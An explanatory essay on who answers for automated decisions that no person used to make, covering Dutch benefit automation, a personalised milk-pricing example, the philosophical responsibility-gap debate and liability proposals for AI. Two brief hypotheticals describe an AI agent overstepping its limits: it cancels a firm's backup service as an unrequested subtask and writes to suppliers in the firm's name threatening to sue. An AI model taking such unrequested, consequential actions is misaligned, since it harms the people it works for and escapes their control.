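# Who is accountable for automated decisions that no person used to make

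## Decisions that nobody made before software made them

An automated decision is a choice that a computer program makes without a person choosing in the particular case, such as whether to grant a benefit, what price to show, or which advertisement to display. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses "decision" to mean only the output of a computational procedure. That definition doesn't require the program to have a mind, and it is enough for asking who must answer for the output.

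Many automated decisions were never made by a person. Market traders and car salesmen haggle with each buyer, but no supermarket employed someone to pick a separate price for each customer, and no firm had a clerk who re-ranked its workers every few seconds. People often discuss automation as if software had always replaced a person, as when a bank replaces a loan officer with a scoring program. In that case, one can start by asking who answered for the loan officer. A decision's human predecessor is the role, if any, whose holder made the same decision before automation. An unowned decision is an automated decision with no human predecessor. Somebody may still have to answer for an unowned decision, since the term describes only its history, but it is difficult to say who, and on what ground.

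### When a machine takes over a clerk's decision

The Dutch student grant is a clear case of software replacing a human decision-maker. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials once had wide discretion to judge each applicant's talent and need. An official might guess the income of a shopkeeper who kept poor accounts, or give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could also pay for an education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, though they still formally made the assessment. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, the computer decided applications alone, and a person looked at a case only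 if the student objected.

The Netherlands also automated its speeding fines. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a driver could choose to give only a warning. Cameras and a central collection agency then took over, and fines went out with no human intervention. Computers also decided about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns and, by 2014, 77% of child-benefit applications, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). People used to make each of these kinds of decision, so one can say who made it, who signed it off, and where a citizen could complain.

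Regulators tend to assume that automated systems take over decisions people used to make. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, applies its rules on automated decision-making to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Canada's federal directive covers systems that replace or assist an official's judgment, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains. Taken literally, "replace" implies that a person made the decision before. But the rules may also cover decisions that no person ever made. The Californian definition of "substantially replace", quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), depends on whether a business uses the output to decide without human involvement, and such decisions could meet that test. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise suggests that the Canadian directive may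 extend to an AI agent that delegates or transacts.

### Five ways to lack a predecessor

The simplest way for software to create a new decision is to choose case by case where a single rule or default used to apply. For example, a shop that charged everyone the same price for milk might begin to set a separate price for each shopper. A person set the old price, but nobody had considered what each individual shopper should pay.

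Software can also make a familiar decision continuously. Investment committees have long decided how to spread a portfolio, but they did it at meetings, and nobody was on duty to make that decision at every minute of the night. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece on the blog of a professional body for investment managers, opens with a portfolio that rebalances at 3:07 a.m. because volatility has crossed a threshold, while no manager is awake and no committee is meeting.

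Other choices are too fast or too numerous for people to make. In *The Need for Smart Enough Systems (Part 4)*, a 2007 article for business managers, Taylor and Raden call some decisions "unattended", such as those at a cash machine or on a website, where no person is present to decide. Speed can also change the choice itself. If a trading program sends an order within milliseconds of a price movement, a human trader could not have placed the same order, because the price would have moved again before the trader could act.

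An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, which it chooses itself. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to cut the firm's software bill, and the agent cancels the backup service. The cancellation is an emergent subtask, a step the manager neither requested nor foresaw. Companies are still working out who should have authority over what agents do. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from the research centre MIT CISR, addresses this question and reports that its main example, a New Zealand telecoms company, had more than fifty agents in operation.

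Finally, several systems can interact and produce a result that none of their operators chose. When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, the record passes to the child-benefit agency, whose computer prepares a claim. Notice of that decision goes to another agency, whose computers start processing a means-tested supplement. Zouridis and colleagues call this a chain reaction. They also found that staff sometimes could not delete a retracted decision once the system had stored it as a code, and could only attach a note saying it was wrong. A family might receive the wrong supplement even though every computer in the chain had worked as its agency intended.

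These kinds overlap. A price that differs by shopper and changes by the minute is both finer and continuous, and in a large shop no staff could set all such prices themselves. The kinds also differ in how close they are to a decision a person once made. Someone used to set the shop's single price, but nobody ever set the joint result of several agencies' computers.

### A shop with 100 million quotes a day

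A shop manager might set prices for 2,000 items each week. If the shop then installed software that could quote each of its 50,000 daily shoppers a different price for each item, there would be 100 million possible quotes a day. At five seconds a quote, setting them by hand would take more than 17,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

Shops used coarse prices partly because changing them cost money. *The Magnitude of Menu Costs*, by Levy, Bergen and colleagues, used data from 1991 and 1992 and found that the average store in four large American supermarket chains changed 3,916 prices a week, out of about 25,000 products, at 52 cents a change. A fifth chain, which was required by law to put a price tag on every item, spent $1.33 a change and repriced 6.3% of its products a week, compared with 15.7% at the other four.

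Digital shelf labels remove much of that cost, and Ipsos' *How digital shelf label expansion signals a new era for supermarkets* reports that Walmart is extending them across its whole chain. So far, they have not led to constant repricing. UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025) reports that the economists Robert Sanders and Ioannis Stamatopoulos found no surge pricing in over 180 million product-level observations. Coupons in the News' *Nothing to Fear Here* (2025) reports that about 4.5% of prices in the stores they studied changed on an average day, and that this share barely moved after the labels arrived. A shelf label also shows everyone the same price, so quoting each shopper a separate price requires an app, a website or a personal coupon. The 100 million figure is an upper limit on what the software could do, and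 hardly any shopper looks at every item.

Perhaps the manager made all of those quotes, and was already doing so before the software came. Taylor and Raden argue that blanket policies hide many "micro decisions". A firm that sends a marketing letter to some of its 10,000 customers has made 10,000 decisions, one for each customer, whether or not they receive it. A firm that sets a fixed price has decided to offer that price to everyone who asks. By this count, the manager was already making 100 million identical decisions a day and the software only varies them, so every quote would replace a decision that a person used to make.

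Taylor and Raden urged managers to take control of choices they had overlooked. The contents page of their book, *Smart (Enough) Systems*, includes the maxim that organisations should manage all their decisions "as though they are deliberate", which implies that many are not. A manager who prices milk at $3.00 has a reason for that price, but no reason, good or bad, why one shopper should pay $3.20 and the next $2.90.

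The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb draw the line elsewhere in *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (2022). They define a rule as an action that does not adjust to circumstances, because whoever chose it had no signal to adjust by. Prediction supplies that signal and so makes a decision possible, meaning an action that fits the predicted state. In these terms, the single price was a rule, and the separate quotes are new decisions that have replaced it. Agrawal and colleagues contrast this account with the usual economics of AI, which focuses on the human tasks that machines will take over. They also explain why people forget that there was a decision to make. In the story of the three little pigs, a brick house is worth its cost while there is a wolf about. Once the building code requires brick, people keep building with it even after the wolves have gone. A single price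 for everybody may be a rule of this kind, so familiar that people no longer see it as a choice.

Both accounts leave out how the manager chose a way of making decisions. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999) gave that name to the choice of a strategy for avoiding or simplifying later choices. Sunstein (2023), in a chapter with the same title, writes that a rule fixes the results of individual cases in advance, or very nearly. Delegation takes little thought beforehand and passes the burden to someone else. By setting one price per item, the manager had adopted a rule and could have said on Monday what any shopper would pay on Thursday. Installing the software is closer to delegation. The manager chose the software, perhaps a profit goal, and perhaps a price floor and ceiling, but cannot say what a given shopper will pay.

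So the manager set the 2,000 prices and, through them, every identical quote that followed. Once the software is running, the manager has chosen to let quotes vary and has set any limits on them, but has not chosen the quotes themselves. The manager must still answer for them. People delegate partly to shed responsibility. Sunstein recalls Jean Bodin's argument for independent judges, that a monarch could point to them when a necessary decision was unpopular. A shop can point to its software in much the same way, though judges, unlike the software, could explain their reasons when asked.

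### Where the discretion went

Even if the manager did not choose the quote, somebody chose how the software would arrive at it. This is Bovens and Zouridis's central point. They describe how discretion, the room to choose within the rules, moved from the officials who met the public to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned statutes into code. These people had to decide what a vague term meant and which agencies' records to connect. In one instance, designers built a particular reading of the travel-expenses scheme into the student-finance program, and an administrative court rejected that reading. The court could therefore correct a designer's choice, even though the designers had never decided anybody's case.

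Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *From prediction to transformation*, expect a similar shift in companies, with the right to decide moving to wherever judgment is still needed when prediction is very accurate. But people without formal authority can have much of the control in practice. Zouridis and colleagues report that at the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of software developers with no formal power to decide steered much of what the agency built. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve each new application. A decision owner is the person or role that has authority over a decision and must answer for it, and formally these agencies had one. Yet in the benefit and tax systems, not even the IT experts could isolate the decision rules from the surrounding process, so it is hard to see how a manager could have explained them.

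The argument applies only partly to the shop. When a grants law has an if/then structure, a designer can translate it step by step and work out what the program will do for a given student. A designer whose pricing software learns from sales chooses the goal and the data, but may not know any of the prices it quotes. CFA Institute says that in systems of this kind "the decision equals system design". Its test case is a portfolio that slowly builds up a concentrated risk although no single trade breaches a limit. It concludes that accountability is spread across design, approval and oversight, which doesn't tell an investor which person is accountable. The design may also go unsupervised. In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma settled regulators' charges for $90 million, after a researcher had altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight.

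### Three senses of answering for something

"Who is responsible?" combines several questions that can have different answers. A person is morally responsible for an outcome when their relation to it makes it fitting to blame them, praise them or demand their reasons. A man who promises to sit with a dying friend and goes to the cinema instead is open to blame, even if no court or committee ever hears of it.

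Bovens's 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its decisions, the forum can question and judge them, and the actor may face consequences, such as a call to resign. The standard example is a minister answering to parliament. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Bovens also says consequences must be possible, because without them the actor is only supplying information.

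Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a person can be liable without being morally to blame. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and the owner took reasonable care.

A shopper who discovers that a neighbour paid less for the same milk might want an explanation, a refund, or someone to blame. The manager may owe an explanation for a price they never saw, and the company may owe a refund, even though no individual has done anything blameworthy. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine does something for which a human would be responsible, yet nobody is. The shop's case qualifies if a person who set the same price would have deserved blame. Another approach, the counterfactual baseline, is to consider who would have been accountable if a person had set the price, or if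 the shop had never automated. This is difficult to apply here because no such person ever worked at the shop.

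## Whether anyone is responsible: the responsibility-gap debate

Philosophers have argued about responsibility gaps since Matthias (2004) described one in *The responsibility gap*. Matthias imagined a lift whose software learned the building's traffic patterns as it ran, and whose manufacturer could no longer predict what it would do. The lift left an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive missed a meeting at considerable cost. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for the delay.

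### No control, no responsibility

The first premise is that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. A candle has no written manual, but everybody knows how to use one. The owner is responsible if they use it properly and burn the house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

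The second premise is that manufacturers and operators lack this control over learning machines. A programmer can read and correct every line of a conventional program. In a neural network, what the machine has learned is spread over many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, and a machine that learns while in use keeps changing them. It learns by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes even if engineers can prove that its average performance will improve. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can foresee or prevent a particular mistake, so neither is responsible for it. Matthias adds that people won't give these machines up, so the gap will remain until people find some way to deal with it in morality and law.

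Some of the machines in the article replace a person, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. The lifts make decisions closer to the kind no person used to make, since no human could direct sixteen of them in a ninety-floor building in real time. The argument applies equally to both kinds of machine, because it depends only on who controls the machine now.

The weak point of Matthias's argument is how much control it requires for someone to be responsible. A manufacturer might reply that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. Matthias answers in a footnote that such a figure doesn't guarantee against error, and so doesn't help with responsibility. This standard seems too strict. A surgeon who knows that three in a hundred patients die from an operation can't tell which three will die, but is still responsible for deciding to operate.

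### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion in *Killer Robots* by ruling out each candidate for blame. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when there is no pilot.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices they could not predict, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer would normally answer for a shell that lands off target, but if the aircraft, unlike a shell, chooses its own target, punishing the officer means punishing someone for a choice they did not control. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can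 suffer in a way that might move people to sympathy or remorse, and Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will. Child soldiers present the same difficulty, because they decide enough for themselves that their commanders do not control them, but they are too young to bear the responsibility. Sparrow holds that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

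This argument works only if its list of who might be responsible is complete, and the list omits the army and the state. It also depends on the machine acting for reasons of its own. Sparrow accepts that when a weapon is merely unpredictable, like artillery, the officer who orders its use remains responsible. Software that learns from sales what to charge for milk is unpredictable in the same way, so by Sparrow's reasoning the shop manager who switched it on is still responsible for its prices.

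### Controlling a risk without controlling the result

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap more exactly. A gap arises when a "merely minimal agent", which can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be morally responsible, does something that nobody is responsible for, but that a human would have been responsible for doing. Floods and landslides also do harm, but they leave no gap because they are not agents. The comparison with a human is awkward where no human could have done the same thing.

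Himmelreich then denies that autonomous weapons leave a gap of this kind, at least for want of control. On his test, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that:

- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound controls whether the compound is hit. If the order is instead to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, the commander does not control which target the drone picks, because it might have picked another in a slightly different situation. The commander still controls whether the drone might bomb anything at all. Himmelreich describes this as control over the outcome that the drone bombs some target or bombs none. Taken literally, that outcome occurs even if the drone never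 leaves its hangar, so the description has to include the launch. The commander therefore controls whether to impose a risk.

Suppose the shop manager lets the software charge between $2.80 and $3.30 for milk, and one shopper sees $3.20. The manager controls the spread of prices, because prices vary within those limits whenever the software is on and everybody pays $3.00 whenever it is off. But the manager does not control the $3.20 quote, since a slightly different sales history might have produced $3.10. The shopper can fairly ask why prices differ, why the ceiling is $3.30 and whether anyone checks who ends up paying more, but cannot fairly expect the manager to defend the $3.20 itself.

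People are commonly held responsible for creating a risk even when they don't control the outcome. A killer who sets off a device that kills one of two captives at random doesn't control which one dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. A mountain-rescue commander who orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger die has to explain the decision, even if it was right. Himmelreich's claim is mainly about this duty to explain. Whether the commander also deserves blame depends on what they knew and how careful they were. Other philosophers would go further and trace responsibility for the $3.20 back to the decision to install the software, much as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash is traced back to the decision to drink.

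Responsibility usually requires foresight as well as control. Himmelreich thinks any commander can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and a shop manager can surely foresee that automated pricing will set some high prices. Emergent subtasks are harder to foresee. An office manager who asks an AI agent to cut the software bill can foresee that it may cancel something useful, but perhaps not that it will write to suppliers in the firm's name and threaten to sue them.

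Criminal lawyers have the same trouble, as Danaher (2017) explains in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, which discusses work by the legal scholar Neha Jain. A woman who gets her ten-year-old son to put poison in his father's tea is guilty, because she intended the result. A military commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes that the commander should have known about. But lawyers disagree about whether a reckless person must have recognised the specific harm or only its general kind. It is also unclear what a reasonable commander ought to foresee when a machine does something unprecedented.

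### Four gaps, and the wish to punish

Even if the manager answers for the risk, another kind of responsibility may be missing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, which the shop example can illustrate.

| Gap | What is missing | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Nobody intended the $3.20 quote or was careless about it |
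| Moral accountability | A person who can explain their conduct to those it affects | The manager has no reason to give the shopper for the price |
| Public accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to citizens or a public body | A regulator asks how the price came about, and nobody can say |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties to prevent harm and can carry them out | Nobody's job includes checking who pays more |

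Matthias was mostly concerned with culpability, but decisions that no person used to make seem especially prone to the gap in active responsibility. When a bank replaces a loan officer with a scoring program, it can pass the officer's duties to whoever runs the program. A shop that starts setting the price of milk for each shopper individually has no existing list of duties to pass on, and may not notice that it needs to draw one up.

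*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) describes another gap, which arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves the punishment. People who suffer harm tend to look for a culprit, and experiments suggest that they base the punishment more on the culprit's blame than on how well it would deter future harm. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But robots lack the moral capacities to deserve punishment, and their makers may be too far removed from what the robots did to deserve it either.

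Danaher thinks a retribution gap is harder to fix than a compensation gap. The law can make a company pay even if it was not at fault, or have an insurance fund pay the victims, but it cannot make an innocent person deserve punishment. Danaher does not claim that the retribution gap must be filled. The gap also won't always be large, because unowned decisions often do small amounts of harm to many people, and few shoppers want anyone punished over 20 cents.

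### Volunteers

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes filling the gap by having a person of high enough rank accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, even with no causal link to it. The person would take on this responsibility in exchange for the prestige of high office.

A shop could easily copy this by writing into the manager's contract that the manager answers for every quote. This arrangement doesn't require that a person used to do the job, and it would even cover emergent subtasks, because the manager signs for everything at once. Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault. A manager who did wrong is blameworthy even without a signature, and signing can't make a manager blameworthy who did nothing wrong. At most, a signature can create a duty to explain or to pay.

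Kiener suggested that people can make themselves answerable by saying so, even after the harm, much as a patient permits an operation by consenting to it. This suits decisions that nobody knew the software was making. The manager hears about the $3.20 quote from an angry shopper, says "that's mine to answer for", and from then on owes an explanation. But the manager can also keep quiet, and any explanation will be poor if the manager can't find out why the software set that price.

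Trystan Goetze argues that those who build a system ought to take responsibility for what it does because they are, in Goetze's phrase, morally entangled with it, much as parents are with what their children do. A parent whose child breaks a window apologises and pays for it. Unlike a purely voluntary scheme, this account creates a duty, but the duty falls on the developer. The engineers who wrote the pricing software may never have heard of this shop, whereas its manager chose to use the software. Entanglement alone does not determine which of them should answer to the shopper.

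Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, now argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, separates responsibility gaps from what philosophers call the problem of many hands, where several people are responsible and the difficulty is to work out who answers for what. It treats the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, in which nearly 200 people died, as a case of the second kind. A crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. The milk shopper may face the same difficulty. The shop, the software vendor and the developer can each say truthfully that somebody else made part of the decision, and the shopper may give up before reaching the right one.

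### Doubts about the gap

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of technology. The shop can correct, restrict or withdraw the pricing software, and these are recognisable ways of responding to bad conduct. None of them gives the shopper an explanation, so a person still has to provide one.

Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would matter. The challenge is fair, because people readily accept some losses that are no one's fault. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth loses a vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the loss. Similarly, if the shop refunds the 20 cents and nobody was careless, it is hard to see why it matters that there is no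 one to blame. But Königs's doubt is more convincing about blame than about explanation. A shopper who pays more than the neighbours every week for a year has good reason to want to know why, even if nobody did anything wrong.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also reject the idea of responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think people should worry instead about control gaps, which exist when a machine carries more risk than is morally acceptable. A self-driving car that crashes too often has a control gap, regardless of who is responsible for any particular crash.

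This is probably the most practical of the replies, since a company can look for a control gap before anyone is hurt. But it needs a standard of acceptable risk, which is easier to find when a machine replaces a person. A bank can compare its scoring program with the record of its loan officers. The shop has no record of a person setting prices for each shopper, so somebody has to decide how much variation is acceptable, and at whose expense.

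### Procedures that leave nobody responsible

Computer scientists have studied responsibility gaps as a property of decision procedures, with or without machines. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) adopts a definition in which a person is responsible for an outcome if at some point they had a strategy that would have prevented it, whatever anyone else did. A procedure is gap-free if every possible outcome has at least one responsible person.

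Their example is the launch of American nuclear missiles. The President gives the order, and two officers must then turn keys twelve feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, since any one of them could have prevented it. If an officer refuses the order, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

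Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure leaves no responsibility gap exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, however events unfold, one person could at some point have forced either result. In their example, a dean can decide a question alone or pass it to a committee of three, which votes. No committee member can determine the result alone, but the dean could have, so the dean remains responsible after handing the question over.

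The shop manager resembles the dean. Keeping a single price of $3.00 would have prevented the $3.20 quote, so on this test the manager is responsible for the quote itself, not just for the spread. Himmelreich reaches a different result because he also requires that the order reliably produce the outcome, while Naumov and Tao ask only whether the person could have prevented it. When people have incomplete information, Naumov and Tao add that they must have known which strategy would work. Someone who draws the short straw fails this condition, because they could have drawn the long one but couldn't tell which it was. The manager meets it, because the manager knew how to prevent personal prices.

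Gaps are more likely when several parties act. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use the example of a prisoner who will be executed unless both a clemency board and the governor support a reprieve. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, whichever decided first. Agencies with linked computers could be in the same position. Neither agency is responsible for a wrong payment if stopping it needed both of them, but both are responsible if either could have stopped it alone.

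Finding such gaps is difficult too. Jiang and Naumov show that even when each party acts only once, in a fixed order, checking a compactly written procedure for gaps is "Π3-complete". Problems of this kind are thought to be harder than the scheduling and routing problems that already take computers too long to solve at large sizes. An organisation with hundreds of interacting systems can't count on a quick general test.

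Still, a gap in this sense need not be a moral gap. Both papers base their test on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. They quote it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in order to argue against it. A governor who refuses a reprieve out of spite seems blameworthy, even if the board's refusal had already decided the outcome.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

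Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, ask whether responsibility can always be shared out among people and AI agents who act together. They set four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only those who causally affected an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome when they acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is above some minimum.
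- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Their theorem is about feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. Each agent's autonomy score is the proportion of its actions that its human supervisor would not approve, multiplied by the proportion of its beliefs that are independent of the supervisor's. Let *A* be the lowest score among the agents in such loops, and *n* the number of participants in the smallest loop. In their model, no participant can foresee the loop's joint result with a probability above 1 − *A*, so the participants' shares of responsibility add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). When *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, that total is below 1, and some responsibility belongs to nobody. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667.

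None of Tibebu and Shemtaga's three worked examples starts out past the threshold. A hospital with a physician, a diagnostic model and a treatment recommender in a loop scores 0.175, a trading firm scores 0.621, and a government office has no loop. A gap appears only when they raise the trading agents' autonomy, to a score of 0.700, which leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. They also simulated 3,000 collectives, which behaved as the formula predicts, but have not measured autonomy in a real organisation.

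The proof needs three further assumptions. The first is that each agent's behaviour mixes what a human would want with what the agent chooses for itself, which plausibly describes an AI agent that follows instructions but picks its own tools. The second is that anyone who affects an outcome has some ability to foresee it, and anyone who can foresee it has some ability to affect it. Real organisations routinely violate this assumption. An auditor may see a problem coming and have no power to stop it, while a clerk's typing error can change a price the clerk does not know about. The third is that feedback settles into a single stable result, which excludes systems that drive each other to extremes.

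The foreseeability condition is harder to accept than any of these. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins it, points it at a stranger and fires. If the stranger dies, the man had only a one-in-six chance of causing the death, so under this condition he can bear at most a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody else can bear the rest. The conditions therefore fail even though no machine or loop is involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a proper division always exists below their threshold, but they assume that the participants' chances of foreseeing the result add up to at least 1. Himmelreich would say that the man is answerable for the risk he took, and most people would say he is fully responsible for the death.

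Under the theorem, machines can also hold shares. In the hospital loop, the physician's share can be at most 82.5%, so the rest must be assigned to the two programs. Matthias and Sparrow would already call that a responsibility gap, even well below the threshold.

The model fits the shop badly. The software quotes a price, the shopper buys or walks away, and the software learns from the result, so the two form a loop. According to the theorem, only members of the loop, here the software and the shopper, can bear responsibility for what they jointly produce. This excludes the manager who installed the software and set its limits, because the model takes the arrangement of people and machines as given and leaves out the decision to set it up.

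Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole. Companies already answer for things in this way. A shop that owes a customer 20 cents can pay it without working out each employee's share of the mistake. Matthias has also come to emphasize the responsibility of companies, and The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

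## The counterfactual baseline: asking who would have answered had a person decided

The counterfactual baseline is a family of tests based on what would be true if a person had made the decision or nobody had automated it. Three of these tests are easy to confuse. Suppose a bank's scoring program refuses a loan to a customer who could easily have repaid it.

- **The ownership test** leaves the decision with the role that would have made it without the program. If the head of lending answered for the loan officers' refusals, the head of lending answers for the program's.
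- **The standard-of-conduct test** judges the refusal as a loan officer's would be judged. If a competent officer would have spotted a typing error in the customer's income, the refusal was careless.
- **The harm test** compares the customer's position with what it would have been without the program. If the loan officers would also have refused, the program did the customer no harm.

The tests can give different results. A program might turn away fewer good customers than the loan officers did, yet refuse one for a reason that would have got an officer dismissed. Customers as a group are then better off, but the refusal fails the standard of conduct. The ownership test identifies who must answer for the refusal, but not whether that person did anything wrong.

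A bank can apply all three, because it knows who ran its lending, how its officers decided and roughly how often they were wrong.

### A hospital replaces its surgeon

The fullest legal statement of the approach is in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the European Commission asked in 2018 to review liability law. The report describes a hospital whose surgical robot injures a patient. The hospital took every precaution, and nobody could have foreseen the malfunction, which was unrelated to the robot's condition when the maker shipped it. The patient therefore cannot show that anyone was careless. But if a human surgeon had made a comparable mistake, the hospital would have had to pay under vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for wrongs that their staff commit at work.

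The experts thought it inconsistent for the patient to get nothing because the hospital had used a robot. They called their principle functional equivalence, meaning that using a machine in place of a human helper should carry the same liability as using the helper. Three of their findings rely on it:

- Finding 3(b) criticises existing law where victims of new technology get less compensation than victims of equivalent human conduct.
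- Finding 18 would give anyone who uses an autonomous machine as others use human helpers the same liability as an employer has for those helpers.
- Finding 19 would judge the machine's performance by the standard for human helpers until machines do better than people. After that, the standard would be comparable technology that the operator could be expected to use.

The hospital example shows how the switch in finding 19 would work. If the robot makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made, it has clearly performed badly. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, the question is whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, as it might be with an X-ray machine. The experts found this the most convincing answer but reached no final conclusion on the benchmark.

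Treating machines like human helpers doesn't guarantee compensation, because countries differ on when employers are liable. A German employer can escape vicarious liability by showing that it chose and supervised the helper with care. In Austria, an employer is vicariously liable only if the helper was unfit for the work or the employer knew the helper was dangerous. Under functional equivalence, someone hurt by a well-chosen machine in either country might get nothing, just as if a well-chosen employee had hurt them.

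### The careful and competent driver

British law on self-driving vehicles combines a standard of conduct with a harm test. The *Statement of safety principles* section of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write principles that aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer with them than without them.

In *Automated vehicles*, a consultation published in June 2026, the government proposed holding automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver, although the Act would allow a higher one. It argues that such a driver is already better than average, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. When an earlier government suggested much the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% were opposed. Some people still think it is too low, and a call for evidence in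 2025 produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact benchmark, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce reliable statistics, and collision records are patchy in some police areas. The government proposes to check behaviour instead, such as whether a vehicle anticipates hazards and obeys traffic rules. It expects vehicles that drive well to make the roads safer overall, which is likely but not certain. The consultation cites research by the self-driving company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States. This is good evidence about how the cars drive, but the total number of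 crashes could still rise if cheap driverless taxis led people to travel much more by road.

Some respondents also listed abilities that no human driver has, such as passing on what one car learns to the whole fleet. If a fleet repeats one car's mistake at the same junction for a month, comparing each car with a careful driver won't show that the fleet failed to learn from the first mistake. The government would leave this kind of learning to other parts of its rules.

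### Standards for machines without intentions

Many laws depend on what a person intended or knew, so a company might escape them by using software that has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose objective standards to prevent this. Courts could presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of what it does, or they could disregard intention and ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care. A company whose program makes a contract for it can't object that it did not know what the program was doing. If a program manages a client's money in a role that demands the highest care from a person, the company must meet that standard.

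Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's actual states of mind partly to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone accused of making online threats at least knew of and ignored a substantial risk that others would take the messages as threats of violence. Without that requirement, people might censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin say today's programs have no such freedom to protect, so the law can judge them by their behaviour, though the duties still fall on people and companies.

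*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes legal duties for AI agents themselves, though without giving them rights. It would also require companies to design agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of the proposal, traces it to agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Those rules assume that human agents must obey the law even when told to break it, which stops the people they work for from profiting by pushing harm onto others. Without an equivalent duty for AI agents, a company could replace its staff with agents that owed the public less, which O'Keefe and colleagues call manifestly unjust.

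They suggest several ways to apply laws that depend on a state of mind. In one, an AI agent commits a version of an offence if it does the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. Legislators have drafted similar comparisons. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers liable for certain harms if their model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime when done by "an adult human of sound mind".

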